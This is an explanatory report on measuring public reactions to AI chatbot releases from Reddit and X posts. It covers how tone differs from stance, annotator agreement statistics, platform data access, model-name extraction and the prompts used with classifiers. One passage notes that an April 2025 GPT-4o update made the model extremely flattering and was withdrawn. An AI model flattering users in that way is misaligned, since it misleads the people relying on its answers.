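# Measuring public reactions to AI model releases from social media posts

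## What is being measured when posts about AI are classified

Researchers measure public reactions to AI models by collecting social media posts about them, sorting the posts into categories using software, and tracking the size of each category over time. Most of the posts are about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, and rival chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Companies regularly replace the models behind these products, often without changing the product's name, and researchers can compare posts from before and after each replacement.

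Studies of public reactions to AI can cover hundreds of thousands of posts. The Reddit release study (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*) covers 35 model releases and 668,063 posts on Reddit, a site divided into topical forums called subreddits. The r/ChatGPT study (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*) covers 137,154 posts made in one subreddit from December 2022 to November 2025.

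Machines classify the posts mainly because there are so many. A person who spent thirty seconds on each of the 668,063 posts would need about 5,600 hours, close to three years of full-time work. Surveys are an alternative, but someone has to write the questions in advance, and Dai and colleagues argue that a product with nearly a billion users will have effects nobody can predict. Usage logs would also help, but the companies hold them and publish little.

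The usual output is a label share, the percentage of posts in a period that carry a given label:

label share on day t = (posts on day t with the label) ÷ (all posts on day t)

Dai and colleagues compute each label's share of posts daily and then average it over 30 days, because their forum has a median of only 107 usable posts a day. At that volume, a label that fits 2% of posts would appear about twice a day. Rahimzadeh and colleagues plot weekly shares. Of the posts they labelled, 38% were negative toward the model, 20% were positive and 42% were neutral. For OpenAI's models, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025.

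A topic's share of posts can change because the total number of posts changes, even if the number about that topic stays the same. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with a three-year average of 125. A topic with a steady ten posts a day would have fallen from 8% of the forum's posts to 1.4%.

### Five labels for one post

The word "sentiment" is ambiguous. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) found that researchers use it for emotions, opinions, market movements and a loose good-bad scale. The paper compared it to a double-barrelled survey question, which combines two questions but allows only one answer. It helps to distinguish five labels.

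Tone is how positive or negative the words of a post are, whatever they are about. Sentiment toward the model is whether the author is favourable, unfavourable or neither toward a named model; many papers call this stance. It requires a target, meaning the thing the attitude is directed at, which could also be a company or AI in general. An emotion label is a category such as fear, joy or surprise. Reported behaviour is something the author says they did or do, and topic is simply the subject of the post. Here are four invented posts with all five labels:

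| Post | Tone | Sentiment toward the model | Emotion label | Reported behaviour | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5 is terrifyingly good." | Mixed | Favourable | Fear | None | Model capability |
| "Cancelled my subscription after a month of GPT-5. Best decision all year, I feel free!" | Positive | Unfavourable | Joy | Cancelled a subscription | Subscriptions |
| "Worst week of my life, I cry every night. GPT-4o is the only thing that helps." | Negative | Favourable | Sadness | Uses a chatbot for emotional support | Mental health |
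| "Got laid off, feeling awful. Has anyone used GPT-5 to rewrite a CV?" | Negative | Neither | Sadness | None | Job hunting |

One of these four posts is positive in tone and two are negative, but two are favourable toward the model and one is unfavourable. A chart of tone would therefore suggest an unhappy public, while a chart of sentiment toward the model would suggest a fairly happy one.

Tone and stance can differ in real posts too. Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, read 20 tweets that a classifier had labelled "fear", and in nine of them the writer was scared because ChatGPT was so capable. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs, gives the example of a tweet by someone "so excited" to see Donald Trump leave the White House, which is positive in tone but opposed to Trump. The difference can be large across a whole set of posts. *Assessing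 Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reports that 30% of one set of tweets on LGBTQ issues were negative in tone, but only 7% expressed opposition.

Language models do not reliably infer whether a researcher who asks for "sentiment" wants tone or stance. Burnham gave three models from early 2024 separate prompts for sentiment, tone and stance. When asked for "sentiment", the models mostly labelled tone, and a researcher who wanted opinions could expect the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. Newer models may do better, but asking for "sentiment" is still ambiguous.

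The same post can get a different label when the target changes. "Claude writes better code than GPT-5" is favourable toward Claude and, by inference, unfavourable toward GPT-5. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label more than 4,000 tweets for stance toward five targets, including Hillary Clinton and atheism. About a third of the tweets expressed an opinion on something other than the target. The annotators marked fewer than 1% as truly neutral, so the researchers merged those with the tweets that gave no clue either way. The 42% neutral share on Reddit is a similar mixture and doesn't measure how many people have lukewarm views, because Rahimzadeh and colleagues told their classifier to label release notes, requests for help and unclear cases as neutral.

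A post's topic and the behaviour it reports are the easiest pair to confuse. Dai and colleagues count 2,253 posts under a label for emotional support or therapy. Their examples include a post by a user whom ChatGPT helped through a difficult time and one by a user who objects to people shaming those who use it for therapy. Only the first reports using a chatbot for support. A rise in this label could therefore come from more people using chatbots for support, more people arguing about it, or both.

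### Measuring error and agreement

An annotator is whoever assigns the labels, a person or a language model. To find out how often a machine annotator errs, researchers have people label a small set of posts, the validation sample, and treat the human labels as correct. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used 150 posts and the majority view of three people. The rates they published for the negative label imply these counts:

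| | People: negative | People: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: negative | 40 | 11 | 51 |
| Classifier: not negative | 2 | 97 | 99 |
| Total | 42 | 108 | 150 |

Precision is the fraction of posts given a label that deserve it: 40 of 51, or 78%. Sensitivity, which most of these papers call recall, is the fraction of deserving posts that get the label: 40 of 42, or 95%. Specificity is the fraction of undeserving posts that escape it: 97 of 108, or 90%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean:

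F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) = 0.86

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low when either one is low. A classifier that called all 150 posts negative would have perfect sensitivity but an F1 of only 0.44. A classifier with a good F1 can still get the share of negative posts wrong. The one here labeled 34% of the posts negative (51 of 150), while people labeled 28% negative.

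F-scores also indicate how poorly tone substitutes for stance. Mohammad and colleagues tested a hypothetical system that knew the human-assigned tone label of every tweet and converted tone to stance using the best rule for each target. Its average F-score was 53 out of 100 when the five targets counted equally and 57 when all the tweets were pooled. Giving every tweet its target's most common stance, without reading it, scored lower on the first measure, at 40, but higher on the second, at 65.

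Human annotators also disagree with each other, and some of their agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is calculated as (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), where "observed" is the proportion of posts on which two annotators agree and "chance" is the proportion expected if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

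Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators as 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales.

The three people who labelled the Reddit validation sample reached an alpha of 0.71. Raw agreement percentages look better than scores that correct for chance, and they need careful reading. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) reports 77% agreement among five people who labelled each post for trust or distrust in generative AI, but a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's for larger groups) of only 0.42. Part of the gap arises because kappa corrects for chance agreement. The rest arises because the 77% matches the average share of the five who chose the majority label,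 which could not have fallen below 60% because the researchers kept only posts on which at least three of the five agreed. The paper's published breakdown implies that any two annotators agreed on roughly 60% of posts.

### From a post to a published chart

A chart showing the share of posts given each label results from several steps, and each step can distort those shares. The figures below come from the Reddit release study unless another source is named.

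1. Collect the posts. The researchers started from 849,603 submissions in 20 subreddits and dropped about 181,000 that users or moderators had deleted. If moderators remove furious posts more often than calm ones, the chart starts out too mild.
2. Work out which model each post is about. A language model found mentions in about 363,000 posts, but 41.5% of those mentions identified only a company. In a test sample it matched 83% of the mentions a person had found. Complaints that "it got dumber" name nothing and drop out.
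3. Keep the posts with one clear target. Restricting the release comparisons to posts about a single model makes the label easier to assign. It also throws away direct comparisons between models, where some of the firmest opinions are likely to be.
4. Label each post. The annotator may follow tone, miss sarcasm or latch onto a surface cue. The emotion classifier that Leiter and colleagues used tended to read question marks as surprise.
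5. Check the labels. People judged only 26 of the 150 validation posts positive. That is too few to tell whether errors on positive posts differ between models or drift over three years.
6. Turn labels into shares. Classifier errors pass straight into the percentages, and the denominator can swing as it did in GPT-5's first week.
7. Compare release windows, meaning a fixed number of days before and after the release date (46 for OpenAI). Outages, price changes and news stories fall inside the same windows. There may also be a composition effect, a change in the share because different people are posting. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, went from 119 posts in the 25 days before its release to 2,253 in the 25 days after. The negative share rose by 16 percentage points, and most of those 2,253 posts almost certainly came from newcomers to the discussion.
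8. Draw a conclusion about the public, most of whom never post about AI.

### From snapshots to repeated releases

Work of this kind began within days of ChatGPT's launch. In *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) collected 10,732 distinct tweets from 5 to 7 December 2022. They abandoned an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier because it marked balanced tweets as negative. They then labelled 100 tweets by hand for each of nine topics and found mostly enthusiasm, with some worry about misuse in education.

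Leiter and colleagues analyzed 334,808 tweets from the first ten weeks. They marked three ChatGPT updates on their chart and noticed a small, short-lived lift in tone after each, an early example of what release studies measure. Over the whole period, the share of positive tweets fell while the negative share held steady. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, continued to June 2023 and found negative tweets declining. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a growing neutral share can reduce either the positive or the negative share, and Leiter and colleagues did see the neutral share grow.

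Researchers soon switched to language models for labelling. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to classify 33,912 Reddit comments as positive, neutral or negative. The comments came from 388 subreddits and were dated 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023. On 200 comments that two researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.7, and the two researchers' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.63. Labelling topic separately from sentiment allowed the team to report that comments on AI and jobs leaned negative while comments on AI in games leaned positive.

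*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) was probably the widest early study, covering 6.86 million tweets in 14 languages up to May 2023. Each language needed its own classifier, so raw scores from different languages were not comparable. The team therefore scored a random sample of ordinary tweets in each language as a baseline. On a scale from −1 to 1, Japanese tweets about chatbots averaged 0.06, which is slightly positive but lower than the 0.26 average for everyday Japanese tweets. In English, chatbot tweets were more positive than everyday ones, averaging 0.18 against 0.12. The scores also fell after Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023.

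*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls most of the Twitter research descriptive and aggregate. Those studies followed changes over weeks or months, but few compared model releases. Longer records made such comparisons possible. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tracked trust and distrust in about 230,000 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025 and found shifts around major releases. Dai and colleagues tested whether twelve OpenAI releases were turning points and found that posts about therapy and posts about attachment to ChatGPT both began to increase when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Rahimzadeh and colleagues then applied the same before-and-after comparison to all 35 releases they studied and found a statistically significant shift in sentiment for 17.

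Longer records do not always show a trend. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) analysed 151,083 stance-labelled posts and found no evidence of a systematic shift in stance over time, after allowing for changes in the issues discussed and where the posts came from.

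## Collecting posts and working out which model each is about

The forum a post comes from can affect the results as much as a new model does. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in forums devoted to Claude, compared with 28.7% in the other forums they collected. That eight-point gap is larger than most of the changes in negative share they measured around releases. So before labelling anything, researchers have to choose a platform, decide whether to search by keyword or collect whole communities, decide whether to include comments, pick languages and set rules for discarding posts.

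### Platforms and access in 2026

Researchers usually collect posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data from a platform. Many platforms have restricted their APIs or begun charging for them in recent years, so researchers choose platforms partly by what they can afford or get permission to use.

X, formerly Twitter, charges for each post read through its API. It previously offered two flat rates, $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). A software vendor's blog gives the new price as $0.005 per post (Czuryszkiewicz, 2026), and X caps pay-per-use accounts at 3 million posts a month. At that price, the 334,808 tweets in Leiter and colleagues' early study would cost about $1,700. The 6.86 million tweets that Murayama and colleagues analysed would cost about $34,000 and, because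 of the cap, take three monthly billing periods to collect. X charges for irrelevant posts too, so a team searching for "Gemini" to study the AI model would also pay for posts about the star sign.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some projects a free way to collect posts. It requires the largest platforms to give researchers publicly accessible data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public security. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that X gives researchers free access only in cases the act covers. A study of emotional dependence on chatbots might qualify, but a study of whether people prefer GPT-5.1 to GPT-5 probably wouldn't. Enforcement is also unfinished. The European Commission fined X €120 million for transparency failings that included poor access for researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave X six months to carry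 it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Elon Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

Researchers who do get access may not get everything that users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran one fake account on TikTok and one on Instagram during election campaigns and recorded over 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended. They requested the same posts through the official research APIs and retrieved about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram share was low mostly because, for much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came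 from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 100 followers in November 2025, which would exclude only 2.5% of the recommended posts. Live streams and Instagram's temporary Stories were still entirely missing from the research APIs.

Access to Reddit is less settled. Rahimzadeh and colleagues downloaded a public archive of the whole site, while Dai and colleagues combined Pushshift, an older archive, with Reddit's own API. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, argue that legal disputes and policy changes have made such archives largely useless for research. That seems too strong, since the archive behind the Reddit release study runs to December 2025. But they are right that a post is hard to recover once moderators have removed it, and their software avoids this by recording posts as they appear.

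Reddit has also promised a programme for researchers. A speaker at an October 2025 conference complained that it had failed to materialise, according to Snurb's notes, *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025). OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the programme, reports in an undated post, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, that dozens of researchers are taking part in a trial version.

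The EU may soon widen researchers' access to Reddit data. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms, which are services that 10% of the EU population visit monthly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The Commission also listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Approved researchers can request data from these search engines too, so some of OpenAI's usage data could eventually become available for research on systemic risks.

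Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, has an open API. But it admitted new users by invitation only until February 2024, so it has little on ChatGPT's first year.

### Communities, comments and languages

On X, researchers generally search for keywords. This finds posts by people who would never join a forum about AI, but misses complaints that don't contain the keyword. On Reddit, researchers can instead collect every post in the relevant forums. This includes posts like "it's so much dumber today", where the forum gives a clue to what "it" is, but misses posts made elsewhere, such as a teacher's complaint about ChatGPT in a forum for teachers.

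Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected every submission made to 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. To choose the forums, they started with the LLM Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, as of 28 November 2025. They kept companies whose models the public could use and searched Reddit for forums about those companies and their products. After they dropped deleted and removed posts, 68.1% of the remaining posts came from two OpenAI forums, r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI. Any figure pooled across the whole collection, such as the 38% negative share, is therefore mostly about OpenAI.

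A company's forums may also attract an unusual set of its users. Of the posts that mention a single Meta model, 96.2% come from r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own computers. People who use Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp hardly appear. The study can show how hobbyists received Llama 4, but it has little data on how Meta's ordinary users reacted.

Following one forum for years creates a different problem, because discussions can move to other forums. Dai and colleagues found that posts about programming became a smaller share of r/ChatGPT. They suggest that using ChatGPT for code had become too ordinary to post about, and that programmers may have left for more specialised forums. Data from a single forum can't distinguish between these explanations.

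Both studies analyse only submissions, the posts that start a thread, and not the comments underneath. Comments are hard to label because many make no sense alone ("same here", "skill issue"). But leaving them out excludes users who only reply, and probably much of the disagreement. Posting was still spread across many users in the r/ChatGPT study, where 89,346 users wrote the 137,154 posts, an average of 1.5 each, and only 32 posted more than 50 times.

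The choice of platform largely determines the language of the posts. Reddit is mostly in English, and three Chinese companies on the leaderboard (Baidu, Zhipu and Meituan) had no forum there. The forum for Alibaba's Qwen models supplied 976 posts and the one for Moonshot's Kimi supplied 223, compared with 455,045 from the OpenAI forums. These counts are very weak evidence of how popular the models are in China.

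### Whom the filters remove

Deleted and removed submissions made up 21% of everything Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected. Much of this was presumably spam. But removal isn't random, at least on TikTok, where Bekavac and Mayer found that only 54% of the political posts they had recorded were still online weeks later, compared with 79% of the others. If Reddit's moderators remove similar complaints as duplicates, a backlash will look smaller than it was.

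Dai and colleagues also excluded deleted and removed posts. In addition, they dropped posts by the forum's moderators and posts marked as off limits to search engines. As a light spam filter, they dropped any post with fewer than ten words, counting the title, or fewer than two comments.

The ten-word minimum removes short outbursts such as "GPT-5 is awful, give us back 4o", and many posts whose point is mostly in a screenshot. The two-comment minimum removes posts that nobody answered, such as dull questions or posts made in the middle of the night. It may also remove a larger fraction of posts in busy weeks, because readers have more posts to choose from. After GPT-5 came out, for example, about 700 posts a day passed the filters.

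The filters probably removed more posts than they kept. Among posts that mention a single OpenAI model, almost eight times as many come from r/ChatGPT as from r/OpenAI. If that ratio holds for all posts, r/ChatGPT supplied roughly 400,000 of the posts in the Reddit release study. Dai and colleagues kept 137,154 posts over nearly the same period, about a third of that number. The estimate is rough because the two teams collected their data differently.

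Rahimzadeh and colleagues kept short and unanswered posts at first, but their later steps were also strict. They found a model mention in roughly 363,000 of the original 849,603 submissions. Requiring a single mention and filtering out links left 185,181 posts, or 22% of the original submissions. For the release comparisons, they also required some text below the title, so screenshots posted with only a title are missing from those as well.

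### From a name to a model

To match posts to models, Rahimzadeh and colleagues built a list of 189 models, each described at four levels: provider (the company), family (the product line), generation (the release) and tier (the size or version). Claude Opus 4.1, for example, becomes Anthropic, Claude, Claude 4.1, Opus. They then gave each post and the full list to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that they ran on their own hardware, and asked it to extract every mention.

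The instructions required the model to copy the exact words of each mention and leave blank any level that the post's author had not made explicit. It could accept a common misspelling if the context was clear, but it could not guess. It had to return each distinct name only once per post and ignore bare company names such as "OpenAI" or "Google" unless the author used them as the name of a model.

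Literal extraction avoids false precision, but it leaves most mentions vague. These are the shares for the 505,250 mentions it found, with invented examples:

| Most specific level given | Example | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | "ChatGPT got worse" (probably) | 41.5% |
| Family | "Claude got worse" | 28.8% |
| Generation | "Claude 4.1 got worse" | 21.0% |
| Tier | "Claude Opus 4.1 got worse" | 7.6% |
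| Other combinations | | 1.1% |

The provider-only group is surprisingly large, given that the instructions excluded bare company names. The most likely explanation is the word "ChatGPT", a product name that identifies OpenAI but not a model family, since OpenAI's families on the list have names like "GPT" and "o". "Claude", "Gemini" and "Grok" name both products and families, so posts that use them can be matched to a family as well as a provider.

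To check the extractor, one of the researchers read 397 randomly chosen posts without seeing its output and recorded 601 mentions. The extractor had matched 501 of them (83%) exactly. Some of the other 100 may be near misses, such as "ChatGPT Plus" in place of "ChatGPT".

Once the extractor had found a mention, it usually classified it correctly. Its F1 score was 1.00 for the provider and between 0.956 and 0.976 for the other three levels. These are weighted averages, so common models count for more. The published precision is much lower, at 0.763 for generation and 0.773 for tier. A precision of 0.763 and a recall of 0.967 would normally give an F1 of 0.85, so the precision figures presumably give each model equal weight. If so, the extractor is reliable for popular models and noticeably worse for rare ones.

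The check also turned up surprisingly many mentions, about 1.5 per post, while the extractor found about 0.76 per post across the full collection. Missing 17% of mentions can't explain a gap that large. The sample could have included a few posts that list dozens of models, or it could have been drawn mainly from posts in which the extractor had already found something. In the second case, 83% is too high an estimate of the share of mentions the extractor finds.

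### What "ChatGPT got worse" can be attributed to

A post that says "ChatGPT got worse" gives the product, the direction of the claimed change and a date, but not the model. ChatGPT has offered several models at once for most of its history, and free and paying users often get different ones. The author may also be reacting to a usage limit, an outage or a changed setting. Or ChatGPT may not have changed, and the author may have started giving it harder tasks.

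Even an exact model name can be ambiguous, because a model can change while its name stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o extremely flattering, then withdrew the update. "GPT-4o got worse" therefore meant something different in April than in March, and sorting posts by model name can't capture the difference.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues use dates to handle posts that don't name a specific model. For GPT-5, they compare posts about any OpenAI model before and after its release, so a post written after the release saying "ChatGPT got worse" counts in the later period whether or not its author had tried GPT-5. This keeps vague posts that would otherwise be lost, but the result describes the discussion of OpenAI's models after the release rather than opinions of GPT-5 alone.

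When posts are sorted by date, a complaint about a release can count as a positive reaction to it. Suppose someone writes "I loved GPT-4o and I miss it" the day after GPT-5 replaces it. The post is favourable toward the only model it names, so the correct label is positive. The comparison then counts it as a positive post after the release of GPT-5, although it is a complaint about OpenAI replacing GPT-4o. In the week after the release, Dai and colleagues labelled 552 posts, 11.3% of the total, as dissatisfaction with the removal of GPT-4o and the loss of control. Some of those were angry and would have counted as negative, but the affectionate ones may have made the backlash look smaller.

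A strict reading of the single-mention rule would exclude comparisons between models. It would also exclude "ChatGPT got worse when they switched me to GPT-5" because the post contains two distinct names, even though it identifies the model, the event and the author's view of both.

### Bots and posts written with AI

Chatbots write some of the posts about chatbots. An automated account that praises a product has no opinion to measure, so researchers should remove its posts if they can. If someone asks ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint, the post still reflects that person's opinion, although the tidying may change the tone. People on r/ChatGPT also paste in long passages of the chatbot's writing to show them to others. Dai and colleagues found enough of these posts to form a category, which they called "poetic language". The text of such a post is poor evidence of what the person who shared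 it thinks.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably identify AI-written posts in their data. Even with a fairly good detector, deleting every flagged post could remove more human posts than AI-written ones. For example, if 5% of posts are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of human posts, then out of 1,000 posts it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48. Deleting them would also skew the sample if the errors fell mainly on people who write formally.

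An alternative is to look at how each account behaves, but these datasets contain little behaviour per account. The median user in the r/ChatGPT study posted once. The low numbers rule out a few hyperactive accounts dominating the forum, but not thousands of accounts that each post once. The platforms have better information but don't always share it. Bekavac and Mayer found that Instagram sends users' browsers data fields that seem to record whether a post is AI-generated, and that Meta leaves these fields out of its research API.

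Researchers who can't detect bots can still calculate how many it would take to produce a given result. If bots make up the same share of posts before and after a release, and their views don't change, they shrink the measured change and can't create one. To create a change, bots have to arrive with the release. The negative share of posts rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5. If 40% of human posts were negative both before and after, newly arrived bots that post only negative posts would have to account for 17% of the later posts to produce that rise. That is more than 1,500 of the 9,106 posts, a large and probably noticeable campaign. Small changes are much easier to fake. After GPT-4.1, the positive share rose by a statistically significant 1.5 points. If 20% of human posts were positive throughout, fewer than 200 positive bot posts among nearly 10,000 would have been enough to produce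 that rise.

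## Classifying sentiment toward a model

After matching posts to models, researchers have to work out whether each author likes the model. They mostly use one of three kinds of classifier: a word list with rules, a neural network trained on labelled tweets, or a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. Two invented posts show how the three differ:

- Post A: "GPT-5 comes out today and it looks great. Can't wait to try it!"
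- Post B: "Great, they nerfed GPT-5 again. It was good last week."

"Nerfed" is gaming slang for "deliberately weakened". Post A is from someone who is excited but hasn't used GPT-5 yet, while post B is a complaint from someone who has used it.

### Three kinds of classifier

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) introduced what is probably the best-known word list for social media. Hutto and Gilbert paid online workers to rate over 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings for each. They kept about 7,500 that had a non-zero average and reasonably consistent ratings. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

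Five rules adjust these scores. Exclamation marks strengthen a score, and so do capital letters. Words like "extremely" strengthen it too, while words like "marginally" weaken it. A negation such as "isn't" in the three preceding words reverses it. When a sentence contains "but", the words after it count for more than the words before it. VADER then adds up the scores to get a total, s, and converts that to a number between −1 and 1:

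compound score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

Compound scores above 0.05 count as positive, scores below −0.05 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. In post A, "great" contributes 3.1 and the exclamation mark about 0.3, for a compound score of 0.66. In post B, "great" and "good" add up to 5.0, for a compound score of 0.79. Both posts therefore count as positive, and post B, the complaint, scores higher. VADER does not detect the sarcasm, has no score for "nerfed", and treats "was good" the same as "is good".

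VADER is free, needs no training data and can process a large collection of tweets on a laptop in under a second. Hutto and Gilbert reported an F1 score of 0.96 on about 4,200 tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. But their raters judged the tone of each tweet, not the poster's view of a particular target, and the researchers constructed about 200 of the tweets to test the rules. Long posts are also a problem because totals grow with length, so few long posts fall in the narrow neutral band. The VADER documentation, copied on ecosyste.ms, includes an example of splitting longer texts into sentences.

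Twitter-roBERTa is a neural network that Barbieri and colleagues released in 2020. They started with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on about 58 million tweets. They then fine-tuned it to classify sentiment, using about 45,000 tweets that people had labelled positive, neutral or negative.

To classify a post, the network splits the text into words and word fragments and represents each as a list of numbers. Successive layers update each list using the lists around it, so "great" in post B gets different numbers from "great" in post A. The last layer produces a probability for each of the three labels, and the post is assigned the most probable one.

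The labels in the training data describe the overall tone of a tweet, so Twitter-roBERTa would almost certainly label post A positive. Post B is harder to predict, though the network may have been trained on enough sarcasm and complaints from gamers to classify it correctly. Twitter-roBERTa runs on an ordinary computer, but it processes only about 400 words at a time, and researchers cannot specify which target they care about.

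To classify posts with a prompted language model, a researcher writes instructions, a program adds each post to them, and the model generates a reply containing the label. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that had also extracted the model names. They set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero so that repeated runs would give nearly the same labels. Other researchers can download the model and repeat the work. They can't always do that with a model hosted by a company, which may change or retire it.

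This is the most expensive of the three methods. Rahimzadeh and colleagues ran the model on H200 data-centre GPUs. They send roughly 350 words of instructions with every post, so the instructions alone would come to about 65 million words for 185,181 posts. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) warns about this cost and adds that performance can fall as prompts get longer.

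| | VADER | Twitter-roBERTa | Prompted model, with the release study's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (excited) | Positive | Almost certainly positive | Should be neutral |
| Post B (complaint) | Positive | Uncertain | Should be negative |
| What someone has to supply | Word scores | Thousands of labelled tweets | Written instructions |
| Hardware | Laptop | Laptop, or a GPU for large jobs | Data-centre GPUs or a paid service |
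| Can researchers specify a target? | No | No | Yes |

Researchers who use a ready-made classifier still need to test it on posts about AI. Haque and colleagues did so and rejected theirs because it misread balanced tweets. Researchers can measure stance, not just tone, even in a large dataset. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* reports stance toward ChatGPT for nearly 3.8 million tweets.

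### The instructions behind the Reddit results

Rahimzadeh and colleagues begin their prompt by instructing the model to classify the post's sentiment "toward the mentioned LLM/conversational AI system" as positive, neutral or negative. The label is therefore meant to capture stance, which should keep a post about a terrible week from being labeled negative when the chatbot helped.

The researchers give the classifier only a post's title and body, not the name their extractor found, so it has to infer the target of the sentiment. This is easy for most posts that name one model. But in "Midjourney keeps ruining the prompts Claude writes for me", Claude is the only name in the post that is on the researchers' list, so a complaint about Midjourney, an image generator, could count against Claude.

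The classifier may use only what the author states explicitly and may not infer emotions or satisfaction. A post is positive if the author explicitly favours the system or reports a good experience with it, and negative if the author explicitly disfavours it or reports a bad experience. All other posts are neutral, including unclear posts and those that mainly convey information.

A series of defaults then sends further kinds of post to neutral:

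- Announcements, benchmark results, links and general commentary are neutral unless the author gives an opinion of the system. Marketing language doesn't count as the author's opinion.
- Tutorials, demos, shared prompts and possible uses are neutral unless the author reports a good or bad experience.
- An account of doing a task with a model is neutral unless the author says that the model did well or badly, or that they liked or disliked using it.
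- Questions, requests for help, speculation, plans, jokes and excitement to try something are neutral unless they include evidence of an actual good or bad experience.
- A post with both praise and criticism gets the label for its main or current stance, or neutral if it has no clear one.

Finally, the model must return the label and a short explanation in a fixed format that a program can read.

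These defaults make sense for measuring people's experience of a model. Someone who can't wait to try GPT-5 has no experience of it, and counting that excitement as praise would reward OpenAI for its advertising. But whether excitement counts as positive can determine whether a release appears to improve or worsen opinion. Suppose that before a release, 20 of every 100 posts praise the company's current models and another 10 look forward to the new one. Afterwards, 23 praise the models and 2 still look forward to trying the new one. The positive share rises from 20% to 23% under the study's rules, but it would fall from 30% to 25% if excitement counted as positive.

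The rules may also pick up failures more readily than successes. When a chatbot fails, people tend to say so, often while asking for help. "Why does Claude keep deleting my code?" is a question, but it reports a bad experience and should count as negative. People who succeed often just post the result. "I made this game with Claude in an hour" is neutral under a strict reading, although the poster is probably pleased. This difference in how people write could explain some of the gap between the 38% of posts labelled negative and the 20% labelled positive.

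These rules also label some criticism as neutral. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o, many people asked why they couldn't yet use the voice and video features from the company's demo. "When do we get the new voice mode?" counts as neutral, however annoyed the person asking is. The negative share rose by only 1.6 percentage points after that release, which was not statistically significant. The rule about questions may partly explain why the increase was so small.

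The validation sample shows how much the prompt's wording matters. Rahimzadeh and colleagues first labeled posts with a simpler prompt and used those labels to choose 150 for validation, 50 from each category. They then had people label the same 150 posts and ran the final prompt on them with the same language model. The final prompt's counts below are calculated from its published error rates.

| Who or what labelled the 150 posts | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
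|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with the simpler prompt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| gpt-oss-120b with the final prompt | 34 | 65 | 51 |
| Majority of three people | 26 | 82 | 42 |

People labelled only 26 posts in the sample positive, so at least 24 of the 50 that the simpler prompt labelled positive were wrong by their standard. The final prompt came closer but still labelled fewer posts neutral than people did, so the classifier seems to underuse the neutral label despite the many instructions to choose it. Because of how the researchers chose the posts, these counts don't represent the share of each label in the full dataset.

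The neutral label also has to cover posts that the classifier can't interpret. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* recommends giving the model an "I don't know" option. A fourth label for unclear posts could have let the researchers separate posts that expressed no opinion from those whose opinion the classifier couldn't identify.

### What experiments on prompts have found

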